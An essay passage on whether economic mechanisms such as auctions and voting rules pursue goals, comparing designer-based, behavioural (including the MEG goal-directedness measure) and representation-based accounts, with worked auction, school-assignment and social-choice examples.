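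Bidders' beliefs affect the rules more when values are correlated. In Myerson's example, two bidders each have a value of 10 or 100, and each thinks the other's value is twice as likely to be the same as her own as to be different. The optimal auction sells to a high-value bidder for 100, or to one of the two for 10 if both are low. It also makes anyone who reports 10 take a side bet, in which she pays 30 if the other reports 100 and receives 15 if the other reports 10. An honest low-value bidder breaks even on this bet on average. A high-value bidder who pretended to be low would lose 15 on average, which would cancel her expected gain from the chance to buy the item for 10. The seller thus captures the item's whole expected value, which is 70. The sums of 30 and 15 make sense only given those odds. The auction also has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always report 10 and the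 seller gives away the item and a net 20 units of money.

In practice, sellers estimate the beliefs from data. Roughgarden describes an experiment that Ostrovsky and Schwarz ran on Yahoo's search advertising auctions in 2008. Yahoo had been using a reserve of 10 cents for every search term. For each of about half a million terms, Ostrovsky and Schwarz fitted a distribution of advertisers' values to past bids and calculated the optimal reserve, which in many cases was 30 or 40 cents. Yahoo's managers cautiously set each reserve halfway between the old figure and the calculated one. Revenue rose by several per cent, with the largest effects where fewer than six advertisers were bidding. The fitted distributions were used to calculate the new reserves but were not part of the auction itself.

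## The view that the goal belongs to the designer

Economists who write about mechanisms usually say whose goal a mechanism is meant to achieve. Maskin names a designer for each of the main applications. A government that provides roads and schools also chooses how to decide their quantity and financing, and economists often judge the result by its benefit to society minus its cost. A seller of assets chooses the auction format and may care about efficiency or revenue. The framers of the constitution design the voting procedure for a national election, and may have done so long before anyone votes. A home buyer and builder design their own contract and want it to capture every possible gain from the deal. In the energy example, Maskin attributes the social choice function to the authority.

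There is an argument for attributing the goal to the designer. Maskin points out that if the government knew which public goods were best, it could pass a law ordering them, and an auctioneer who knew the bidders' values could simply award the assets. Designers have a goal before they have a mechanism, and they need the mechanism only because they lack information. In an auction, the bids provide that information and a formula turns them into an outcome, but neither is the source of the goal.

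Baliga, Corchon and Sjöström (1997), in *The Theory of Implementation When the Planner Is a Player*, describe how little is left to do once the design is finished. The participants learn the state, send their equilibrium messages and receive an outcome, and a machine or "a mindless servant" could perform the mechanism's part. If a mindless servant can do the job, then doing it does not require wanting the result. They also read the social choice rule as a summary of what the planner wants. If U(a, θ) is the planner's payoff from outcome a in state θ, then

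F(θ) = the set of outcomes a that maximise U(a, θ).

Many different payoffs give the same F. The authority must like oil best in state 1, but it could rank gas second or last in that state without changing F. F records only the planner's first choices, so even on this reading it leaves out part of the planner's goal.

### Purposes from outside and purposes from within

On the designer view, an auction rule is like a street map. One visitor uses the map to find the station, and another uses it to find a museum. The map can be accurate or inaccurate, but it has no destination. Its purposes are those of the people who drew it and the people who carry it.

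The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson defends a general version of this claim in *Organisms* (2013). He calls machines *extrinsically purposive*, because they work towards ends that their makers or users impose, and organisms *intrinsically purposive*, because they act on their own behalf. He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which benefits the elephant itself, whereas the pump in an air conditioner circulates cooling fluid, which helps the air conditioner work and so benefits its owner.

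Nicholson explains the difference by how each system persists. The parts of an organism produce and maintain one another, so the organism repairs itself. A machine needs someone else to build it and to find and replace its defective parts. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) build a theory of agency on a similar contrast. They define goal-directedness by how a system maintains the conditions for its own survival. They note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable state, but that the norms governing their persistence have different origins. If we credit a system with agency whenever an observer can identify a state it tends towards, we can no longer distinguish norms that the system generates from functions that a user has imposed.

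Neither work discusses auctions, but the contrast can be applied to them. If the painting goes to the wrong bidder, the second-price rule suffers no damage, and the next sale follows the same formula. The auction house, by contrast, needs commissions to pay its staff, replaces clerks who leave, and may drop a format that drives customers away. But these activities maintain the auction house itself, which could thrive for decades on a format that often gives paintings to the wrong people. So even if a firm and its rules together form a system that adapts, that system need not be adapting towards efficiency.

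This supports the claim that an auction's purposes come from outside, but it doesn't show that the auction has no goal, because a system can pursue a goal that someone else gave it. A sheepdog pursues the goal of gathering sheep even though that goal came from breeders and shepherds. Nicholson allows for such cases when he says that people who domesticate animals add functions to the ones the animals' parts already had. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat internally grounded purpose as one dimension among several, and they deny that it is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. To show that the goal is only the designer's, a defender of the view needs a further difference between the dog and the auction. The obvious candidate is that the dog sees where the sheep are and changes course when they scatter.

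### Buchanan's objection to Arrow

The designer view also requires that the goal not belong to society. The phrase "social choice function" suggests that society chooses, and some founding texts encourage that reading. Suppose that one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, used such a cycle in 1950 in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. He wrote that if we regard the community as behaving rationally, we must say it prefers A to C, although a majority prefers C to A.

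Arrow then asked whether any other method of combining rankings would do better. Suzumura's *Introduction* (2001) describes the later version of his theorem, which concerns rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking. With at least three options, no such rule meets all three of these conditions: it follows any unanimous preference, it ranks two options using only people's rankings of those two, and it makes nobody a dictator.

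In a 1954 article, the economist James Buchanan objected to the idea that a community could be rational or irrational. He wrote that voting and the market rest on a philosophy of individualism that "presumes no social utility" (quoted by the blogger DBx in *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). Buchanan and Gordon Tullock accordingly declined to discuss "social rationality" in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Buchanan still held this position in 1988, when he wrote that the values of individuals are the only values that exist (cited in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). On this view the cycle is not paradoxical, because each of the three voters has a consistent ranking, and majority rule is a decision procedure with no preferences that could be inconsistent.

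In *Marginal Notes on Reading Political Philosophy*, an appendix to the same book, Buchanan concluded that a positive science of politics should analyse how a set of rules operates, whether or not the rules promote any social goal. He treated ranking alternative rules by how well they would achieve a goal as a separate, normative task, and said that whoever does it should state the goal.

The energy example therefore contains four items: the two consumers' own aims, the officials' aim of a fuel that both can accept, the function that prescribes a fuel for each state, and the table that serves as the mechanism. Only the aims are goals, and people hold all of them. Describing the function as "what society wants" adds another party who wants something, but the consumers and the officials are the only parties in the example.

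On the designer view, a function becomes a goal when someone wants society to follow it. Existing isn't enough, because there are far too many functions. Suzumura counts the rules of Arrow's type for two people and three options, leaving out ties. Each person has six possible rankings, so there are 36 combinations, and a rule can assign any of six social rankings to each one. That makes 6³⁶ rules, or about 10²⁸, and hardly any of them can ever have been anybody's aim.

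Arrow's defenders have a good answer to part of Buchanan's criticism. According to Suzumura, Arrow later called his function a *constitution*, which suggests a process for combining rankings rather than the preference of a collective mind. Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) extends Arrow's theorem to a setting that does not require social choices to be consistent with one another and has no internal notion of "social rationality". His Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), repeats that an exactly similar impossibility holds without that requirement. The difficulty Arrow found therefore does not come from treating society as a person, and Buchanan's objection does not remove it.

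But the reply succeeds because it does not rely on a social agent, so it does not challenge Buchanan's claim about who has ends. Sen's 1993 article also contains an argument that helps the designer view. Sen argues there that we cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. Suppose a dinner guest takes the small slice of cake when the alternative is a medium one, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one. Her choices look inconsistent until we learn that she never takes the largest slice, out of politeness. Sen's argument is about choice in general, but if it also holds for mechanisms, we could not learn what a mechanism is for from a complete list of its outcomes, and we would have to ask the people who chose it.

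### When the designer is hard to find

That request is awkward when the designers are dead. The framers of a constitution may have chosen a voting procedure to keep one faction out of power, and two centuries later people may value it because it yields stable governments. Nicholson's phrase "maker or user" covers both groups but leaves open which one determines the purpose. Designers and users can also have different purposes while the designer is alive. Vickrey proposed the second-price rule to get efficient allocations, and a seller may adopt it, with a reserve price, to make money. If purposes come from users as well as makers, the rule can acquire a new purpose while its wording stays the same, as the map does when a new visitor picks it up.

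Designers can also disagree. Suppose that three framers rank three voting procedures in the same way as the three voters ranked A, B and C. Whichever procedure they adopt, two of them would have preferred the same alternative, so the procedure cannot express a majority aim. Buchanan's objection then applies to the designers, and to phrases such as "the government wants efficiency". In a related complaint about central planning, which Suzumura quotes, Hayek compared people who agree that there must be a plan, but not on its ends, to a group who commit themselves to a journey together without agreeing where to go. A defender of the designer view can accept all this and attribute a separate reason to each person. The home buyer wants a good house for little money, the builder wants to be paid well, and they agree on a contract. It follows that a mechanism often has several goals, or is only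 a rule that people accepted for different reasons.

Mistakes are easier for the designer view to handle. The economist Tayfun Sönmez has spent more than 25 years working on the reform of real allocation systems. Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, counts among the unintended consequences of such systems the effective disappearance of neighbourhood priority from Boston's school assignment between 2005 and 2013. A detail as small as the order in which officials fill the seats can have this effect. Suppose that a school has 100 seats and reserves 50 of them for local children. There are 100 local applicants and 100 from elsewhere, and a lottery ranks all 200, with the two groups evenly mixed. The numbers depend on which seats go first:

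| Procedure | Local children admitted | Others admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No reserved seats | 50 | 50 |
| Reserved seats filled first | 50 | 50 |
| Open seats filled first | 75 | 25 |

If the reserved seats go first, the 50 luckiest local children take them. The local children who remain all have poor lottery numbers, so the open seats go to the 50 luckiest children from elsewhere. The result is the same as with no reserve. If the open seats go first, local children win 25 of them, and another 50 local children then take the reserved seats.

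Officials make a mistake if they introduce the reserve to help local children and then fill the reserved seats first. To call this a mistake, we have to compare the rule's results with a separate standard, and the officials' intention is the natural one. If we inferred the goal from the outcomes, we would have to conclude that the system's goal was a plain lottery and that it achieved this perfectly.

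Sönmez's own method raises a further difficulty, because it separates the person who designs a rule from the people whose objective it serves. The "minimalist" designer is an outsider whom nobody has commissioned. She first identifies the institution's mission (the main objectives of its decision-makers, the system's operators or other stakeholders), for which she often has to study its history. She then checks whether the current rules fulfil that mission, traces any failure to its root cause and changes only that. Sönmez compares her to a surgeon or a mechanic. Just as a mechanic can repair a car without caring where its owner is going, she can redesign an assignment rule without sharing the mission it serves.

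On the designer view, "designer" must therefore cover more than the person who writes the formula. The goal belongs to the people on whose behalf the formula is written or kept, and establishing what they want can take research and negotiation. Sönmez expects some decision-makers to have vested interests in the existing system, so his method includes a strategy for persuading them. An official may then accept a reform for her own reasons while the economist presents it as faithful to the institution's mission. In that case, the mission is partly an interpretation that the parties have settled on, which may not match what any of them had in mind beforehand.

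Sometimes there is no designer. Paul Samuelson, one of the economists who introduced the *social welfare function*, a formula that ranks whole states of the economy, said that it could express the ethical beliefs of a benevolent despot, a complete egoist, a misanthrope or God. As Suzumura explains, Samuelson wanted economists to work out the consequences of any such belief without asking where it came from. The planner in a theorem is often hypothetical in the same way. When Maskin proves that a mechanism implements a given rule, he shows what would work if somebody wanted that rule, and the proof holds even if nobody does. Baliga and colleagues mention a model by Maskin and John Moore that suits cases with no principal present, in which the mechanism is a sort of constitution for the participants. A defender of the designer view should say that a mechanism on paper has no goal until people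 adopt it for a reason. This is reasonable, but it means that saying a mechanism implements a rule does not by itself attribute a goal to anyone.

### Who applies the rules

Even a mechanism with a known designer does nothing until somebody applies it. If the clerk at the painting sale gets a share of the revenue, he could announce that the second bid was 89 instead of 70 and charge the winner that amount. Bidders who expect this have reason to bid less than their values, so the argument for honest bidding no longer holds, even though the published rule has not changed.

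Hurwicz distinguishes the legal game from the *true game*, which includes every feasible move, legal or illegal. Enforcement succeeds when the consequences in the true game make illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. A strong version of this condition would require every illegal strategy to be worse for a player than some legal strategy, whatever the others do. Hurwicz prefers a weaker condition, because a person who normally obeys the law may be worse off obeying it when everybody else is cheating. He counts implementation as successful if the equilibrium outcomes of the true game correspond to those of the game that the legislation envisages.

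The auction house could appoint an inspector to watch the clerk, but the inspector might take bribes. Hurwicz takes the title of his lecture from the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guardians, which seems to call for an infinite series of inspectors. He gives several ways the series can stop. Voters can remove a corrupt supervisor. Three guards can watch one another in a circle. A parking lot can have a device that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. There may also be people he calls *intervenors*, who sympathise with the rules and have enough power or standing to discourage others from breaking them.

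Few of these guardians need to share the designer's goal. The tyre-slashing device has no goals. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation. The operation advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame, and Hurwicz thinks it reasonable to believe that they acted out of self-interest. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, reviews this theory and suggests an alternative based on *curb sets*. A player who expects the others to choose strategies from a curb set does best by choosing from it too. People might then uphold a rule only because they expect others to uphold it.

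Intervenors come closest to sharing the goal, but the sympathy Hurwicz requires of them is with the rules. His example is a judge who honestly tries to apply what she believes the constitution says. She can do that even if she thinks the framers had poor reasons for what they wrote. Similarly, an honest clerk announces 70 as the second bid even if he would rather see the painting in a museum.

A clerk who did want the designer's goal might be less reliable. If he cared about efficiency and suspected that the highest bidder had overstated her value, he would have a reason to set the formula aside, and bidders would have to take his suspicions into account. Baliga and colleagues describe a model by Bhaskar Chakravorty, Corchón and Simon Wilkie in which the person in charge shares a little of the designer's purpose. This "keeper" is benevolent but mindless. She may not work out the participants'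 strategies or draw conclusions from their messages, and she may choose only outcomes that the social choice rule prescribes in at least one state. She could not run Maskin's energy table, because two of its cells contain coal and nuclear power, which the authority's function never prescribes. The table works because the consumers expect to get those fuels if they choose those cells.

So the people who apply a mechanism can be indifferent to its goal, provided they have some other reason to follow the rules. According to Hurwicz, whether enough people have such a reason depends on the society's values and its attitudes to the likely outcomes. His example of failure is Prohibition. Its designers knew what they wanted and made it law, but nobody ever enforced the law effectively.

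## The view that a mechanism pursues whatever its behaviour reliably maximises

On the designer view, we find out what an auction is for by asking the people who chose it. Only the auction's behaviour matters on the behavioural view. If the painting goes to the bidder who values it most in sale after sale, whatever the bidders' values are, then the auction pursues efficiency, whether Vickrey, a greedy seller or a careless clerk wrote the rules. The idea has roots in wartime engineering and the philosophy of mind, and a sealed-bid auction meets the philosophers' test for pursuing a goal more easily than the engineers'.

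### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow propose to study any object through the relation between its inputs and outputs, leaving its internal structure aside. They call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else, as a missile does when it hits a ship.

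Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that this is vague and narrow it with examples. A clock has a designer with a purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun is useful for hitting things, but someone can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because it uses signals from the target to detect how far off course it is and turns to reduce the error, a process called *negative feedback*. They hold that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, though not always during the movement. For example, a snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim on the way.

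Their essay does not mention auctions, but we can apply its categories to them. The sealed-bid painting sale is at best like the snake's strike. The formula turns the bids into a winner and a price, and no later signal shows whether the winner was the right one. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer raises the price until only one bidder is left. The number of surplus bidders acts as an error signal, so this format has the feedback that the sealed-bid sale lacks.

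However, the feedback leads to efficiency only if bidders stay in until the price reaches their value. Suppose the bidder who would pay 90 leaves the room at a price of 50 to take a phone call. The bidder with a value of 40 has already dropped out, so only the one with a value of 70 remains. The surplus of bidders is now zero, and the auctioneer sells her the painting for 50. On the engineers' account, the ascending auction therefore pursues a balance between bidders and paintings rather than efficiency itself.

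### Goals as tools of prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked instead when it helps to treat something as having a goal. We could predict a chess computer's next move by studying its circuits or its program, but it is quicker to assume that it wants to win and look for the best move. Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*. According to Lancaster University's course page *The Intentional Stance*, something is an intentional system in Dennett's terms if we can predict what it will do by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. A good chess program meets this test, whether or not it "really" has them.

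People can disagree about what passing shows. In *True Believers*, Dennett describes two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact that observers can try to guess. On the second, it is more like having talent or style. Someone who takes the first view of goals can still use successful prediction as a sign that a goal is present. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes roughly this position, holding that if it is useful to describe a system as an agent, that is at least good evidence that it is one.

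The sealed-bid auction passes this view's test without any feedback. Anyone who knows the bids and assumes that the auction aims at the highest total reported value will predict the winner every time. In the sale of two items, the same assumption predicts that bidders 2 and 3 win, but not what they pay. A payment moves money from a bidder to the seller without changing the value of the allocation, so the assumed goal is equally consistent with a price of zero or 70 for the painting. To predict the prices, we need the payment rule or a second goal.

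The test may be too easy to pass. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that one can describe even a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter standard, the *unity condition*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food therefore unites behaviour that would otherwise seem unrelated. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so saying that it wants the room to be at 65 degrees adds little.

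By this condition, the painting auction is much like the thermostat. The rule "the highest bid wins" covers every case, so someone who has read the rules can predict the winner as well as someone who attributes a goal to the auction. For VCG in general, the goal and the rule are hard to tell apart, because the allocation rule is an instruction to maximise total reported value.

### From prediction to a number

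MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's test into a quantity, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it optimises some utility function than by guessing at random. In their example, cheese is to a mouse's left or right with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time.

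The calculation starts from a causal model in which the position of the cheese, s, influences the mouse's move, d, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. We then pick a candidate decision, in this case the move, and a candidate utility function U, which is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it misses it.

We also need to know how a mouse with this goal would behave. A perfect mouse would always go the right way, but a clumsy one could have the same goal. So for every level of expected utility that some behaviour could reach, we take the most random behaviour that reaches it. This assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. With a single decision, all these behaviours have the form

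P(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / (sum of the same expression over all options),

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of option d in situation s. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes ever more likely to choose the best option. Negative values of β favour the worst option.

Finally, we choose the β that best predicts the real mouse and compare the result with chance. If there are k options,

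MEG = maximum over β of the average of [log P(d | s) − log(1/k)],

where the average is over what the mouse actually does. The best model of this mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50, while random guessing gives log(1/2), or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

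Rescaling the utility function does not change the MEG score, and a system that cannot affect the utility scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that the behaviour provides for a goal over pure chance. Success at an easy task is therefore weak evidence, as their simulations show. They computed the best possible behaviour for an agent crossing a grid beside a cliff. This behaviour scored 37.8 for its assigned goal when the grid had one goal square, but only 16.8 when it had three, since many more ways of behaving would have succeeded.

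### Scoring the auction

MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss auctions, so what follows is a new application of their measure. Suppose two bidders submit different bids, b₁ and b₂, and the rule gives the item to the higher one. The decision is who wins, and the candidate utility is the winner's reported value. The probability that the model assigns to bidder 1 is then

P(1 | b₁, b₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(b₁ − b₂))).

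As β grows, this probability approaches one when b₁ is higher and zero when b₂ is higher, so in the limit the model predicts every sale with certainty. The log probability of each sale is then 0, and the score is 0 − log(1/2) = log 2, or about 0.69. With ten bidders the maximum would be log 10, or about 2.30, because a random guess would be right only one time in ten.

A rule that always gives the item to the *lowest* bidder also scores 0.69 for reported value, since a very negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this. Their score measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is accidental, and consistently choosing the worst option is also unlikely to be accidental. They mention that one could make the score negative for any behaviour that does worse than chance, which would give the lowest-bid rule −0.69. The sign matters if we want to say that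 an auction pursues high values rather than avoids them. The appropriate sign also depends on what the bids mean. When builders bid for a contract by naming their costs, giving it to the lowest bidder is usually the efficient choice.

Efficiency depends on the bidders' true values, but the rule receives only their bids. If the bids carry no information about true values, and both bidders' expected values are equal, the two options have the same expected utility whatever the bids are. Every β then gives the same prediction, a coin toss, so the score for true value is zero. Any other rule based on those bids would also score zero.

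The cases in between are more surprising. Suppose one bidder values the item at 100 and the other at 0, with either equally likely to be the keen one. The keen bidder submits the higher bid in a certain share of sales, and the amounts reveal nothing beyond which bid is higher. We can score the rule alone, as a system that observes the bids, or we can score the bidders and the rule together, as a system that observes the true values:

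| Sales in which the keen bidder bids more | Score of the rule alone | Score of bidders and rule together |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 51% | 0.69 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

When the keen bidder bids more in 51% of sales, the higher bidder has an expected value of 51 and the lower bidder 49. The rule always gives the item to the bidder with the higher expected value, so it gets the maximum score, even though the item goes to the wrong person in almost half of all sales. MEG measures how well the rule uses the information it gets, not how often the result is efficient. The scores in the right-hand column come closer to what the behavioural view needs, because they fall as efficient results become less frequent, but they are scores for a system that includes the bidders.

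### Which variables and which cases

Any deterministic rule perfectly maximises a utility function that equals 1 if the winner is the one the rule selects for those bids, and 0 otherwise. With this kind of utility function, an auction that gives the painting to whoever comes first in the alphabet scores 0.69, and so does one that follows a fixed list of winners originally chosen by tossing coins. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about any deterministic behaviour, as long as the class of utility functions is rich enough. They avoid the problem by choosing target variables that exclude the system's own actions, and they mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative.

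This weakens the high score for reported value. The winner's reported value depends only on the bids and the rule's own choice, whereas the cheese is in the mouse's surroundings. The score of 0.69 only confirms that the rule follows its formula, which we already knew. Because the formula is simple and refers to value, it would do better than the list of coin tosses under a penalty for complexity. But to show that the auction pursues a result in the world, we need the score for true value, which depends on what bids reveal.

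The score also depends on which cases are included. Suppose the seller can keep the item and sets a reserve price of 1/2. There are then three options, so the maximum score is log 3, or about 1.10. Let the utility be the winner's reported value, or zero if there is no sale. If every auction has at least one bid above 1/2, the rule always picks the best option and scores 1.10. If all bids are above zero but below 1/2, the rule always picks the worst option, scoring 1.10 again if the minus sign is ignored. If both kinds of auction occur, no single β predicts every outcome, and the score is lower. An observer who had seen only the first kind would conclude that the item always goes to the highest bidder, which is false when all bids are below 1/2.

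MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure applies only to the distribution of situations that produced the behaviour. They suggest that changing a system's surroundings, as in Zachary Kenton and colleagues' test for adaptation, might separate true goals from those that merely fit the data. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove bounds on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even if a model of the world guides its choices. We often have only behaviour to go on when studying an animal, but we can read an auction's rule and find the reserve price, which means using evidence beyond its behaviour.

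### Bidders who respond to the rule

MEG treats everything outside the decision as a fixed environment. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) objects that this fails when several agents respond to one another. Its example is two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Neither mouse's choice makes sense without a model of the other. Game theory can handle such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially, and it requires assuming in advance what kind of game the mice are playing.

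Their criticism is about animals and AI systems, but it applies especially to auctions. To score the highest-bid rule, we compare it with a random choice of winner, using the same bids. But the bidders made those bids because the highest one wins. If they knew that the auctioneer would choose the winner at random, they would have no reason to report their values, so their bids might contain no useful information. A fair comparison would let the bidders choose new bids for each rule, which means predicting an equilibrium for each one. The score would then describe the rule and its bidders together.

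Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, apply a behavioural account of this kind to VCG. They regard a group as a collective agent if treating it as a single rational agent predicts what it will do. For example, in a type of AI system called an actor-critic, the critic estimates rewards and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Together they maximise the reward, though neither does so alone.

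Their experiment simulates five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each citizen gains from her own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world total. Every country sets its pollution level by a vote, and the experimenters then reduce some citizens' taste for pollution, as taxes or advocacy might. A neural network learns to translate these changes into changes in the utility function of a single imaginary agent for each country. The experimenters test whether that agent's choices match the results of the votes. Their baseline is a prediction that pollution will stay where it was before the change.

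| Voting rule | Error, country as one agent | Error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The result for VCG follows largely from the set-up. VCG maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, which in this model has the same mathematical form as one citizen's utility. The country therefore behaves exactly like a single agent, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. The result for the median vote is more informative, because nothing guaranteed it in advance. Under the third rule, one citizen chosen at random decides for her country, so part of the error comes from an unpredictable draw.

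The agent in this experiment is the country, which consists of its citizens and their voting rule. Jørgensen and colleagues also give a reason not to count the rule by itself as an agent. Every variable maximises a constant utility function, so they call an agent *non-trivial* only if the way it responds to its inputs changes in at least some circumstances. In the painting sale, this condition excludes the outcome function, because the same three bids lead to the same winner and price whatever the bidders want and however they choose their bids. The bidders meet the condition, since they would bid less than their values if the auctioneer announced that winners must pay their own bids. The rule could score the maximum under MEG because its output changes with the bids, but Jørgensen and colleagues' condition requires a change in the mapping from bids to output.

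### Solvers inside auctions

A defender of the rule might reply that some mechanisms contain an optimiser and so do more than apply a fixed formula. In a combinatorial auction, where people bid on bundles of items, a computer program called a solver searches for the best allocation. A shop that posts a price of 20 does no such search when it sells to anyone who will pay 20 and to nobody else, even if somebody searched for the most profitable price before setting it.

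Many solvers use a method called *branch and bound*. The solver records the best allocation found so far and divides the remaining ones into groups. For each group, it calculates a total that no allocation in the group can exceed. If this bound is no higher than the best total found so far, the solver discards the group. Otherwise, it divides the group further.

In the two-item sale, the solver might begin by giving both items to bidder 1, for a total of 10. The allocations that sell the items separately have a bound of 6 + 7 = 13, so the solver has to examine them, and it finds the one worth 13. If bidder 3 had bid only 3, the bound would have been 9, and the solver could have discarded those allocations without examining them.

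A behavioural test cannot detect this search. Suppose each of the three bidders reports a whole number from 0 to 99 for item A, for item B and for the pair. There are 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, possible combinations of reports. A table listing the best allocation for each combination would give the same results as the solver, so it would get the same score on any measure of behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) uses cases of this kind, in which different internal causes produce the same behaviour, to argue that behaviour alone is inadequate for judging agency.

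Research on AI agents has moved in a similar direction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through a grid to a goal square. In one version the grid contained a key that opened nothing, but the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers point out that a system can fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that a system with different goals may behave well when it has a reason to. They therefore also examined the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of its own position and the goal's. The solver's internal workings are easier to examine, since its programmers know what each step computes.

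The search is arguably a form of pursuit. The solver compares alternatives and keeps the one with the higher total, and it would have kept another if the bids had been different. This is close to the most demanding sense of "pursue", in which a system chooses an action because of where it leads. The solver also continues after a dead end. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats similar persistence as a natural sign of goal-directedness. In one of its tasks, a tower of blocks collapses and the agent can either rebuild it or give up. According to the same paper, however, a language model may repeat an action only because it is stuck in a loop, and the solver likewise continues because its program is written as a loop.

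Ordinary calculation can have all these features. One way to find the square root of 2 is to start with a guess, divide 2 by it, average the two numbers, and repeat with the average as the new guess. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142. Each step reduces the error, and a program using this method stops when the error is small enough. The program has a target and even a kind of negative feedback, yet most people would say that it calculates the root rather than pursues it. Nothing outside the calculation changes unless somebody uses the answer.

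The payments in VCG give a stronger reason to distinguish searching for an allocation from pursuing it. In the two-item sale, the solver repeats its search without each winner in turn, and both times the best allocation gives both items to bidder 1. If searching for an allocation were the same as pursuing it, the auction would be pursuing this one too, while selling the items to bidders 2 and 3. The solver runs the same procedure in all three searches, which differ only in how the auctioneer uses the results. She delivers the items according to the first and calculates the prices from the other two. Saying that the solver and the auctioneer together pursue the allocation they deliver would make the search irrelevant, because an auctioneer who looked up the winners in the table of 10¹⁸ entries would deliver the same items.

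## The view that pursuit requires representation, correction and adaptation

A solver and a table of stored answers can sell the same items to the same bidders, so we can't tell from their results alone whether either pursues anything. We could look instead at what a system would do if things went wrong. When a flock scatters, a sheepdog runs round to the other side. If the sheep began to follow dogs instead of fleeing from them, a good dog would probably learn to lead them into the pen. Some philosophers hold that having a goal requires the first ability, correcting a failure, while some computer scientists hold that it requires the second, adapting when actions have new effects. Neither group was writing about auctions, so the applications below are new.

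### Correcting a failure

List and Pettit (2011), in *Group Agency*, ask whether organisations such as companies can be agents in their own right. On their account, any agent must have representations, which depict how its surroundings are, and motivations, which specify how they should be. It must also process the two together, so that it intervenes whenever its surroundings fail to match a motivation. A goal is therefore a condition whose failure prompts the agent to take corrective action. A sheepdog, for example, has the goal of keeping the flock together because it runs to bring back any sheep that strays.

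On this account, whether a system pursues a goal depends on the roles its states play, not on what they are made of. Moen (2021) explains in *Eliminating Group Agency* that a person's action within an organisation could do the same job as an event in a brain. So we can't rule out that an auction pursues a goal just because it consists of envelopes and a formula.

Luck or rigging might make a system seem to correct failures, so Pettit adds three tests. The behaviour must be *systematically perturbable*, meaning that a change in what the system encounters leads to the change in action that its goal requires. The dog goes left if a sheep does. The behaviour must be *contextually resilient*, continuing in other settings such as a strange field or a snowstorm. It must also be *variably realised*, meaning that it doesn't depend on one arrangement of the underlying parts. The dog would still herd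 sheep if the activity in its brain were somewhat different.

Pettit also excludes anything that runs from a pre-programmed look-up table, even if it behaves just as an agent would. The idea comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up replies its programmers had worked out in advance for every possible conversation up to that point.

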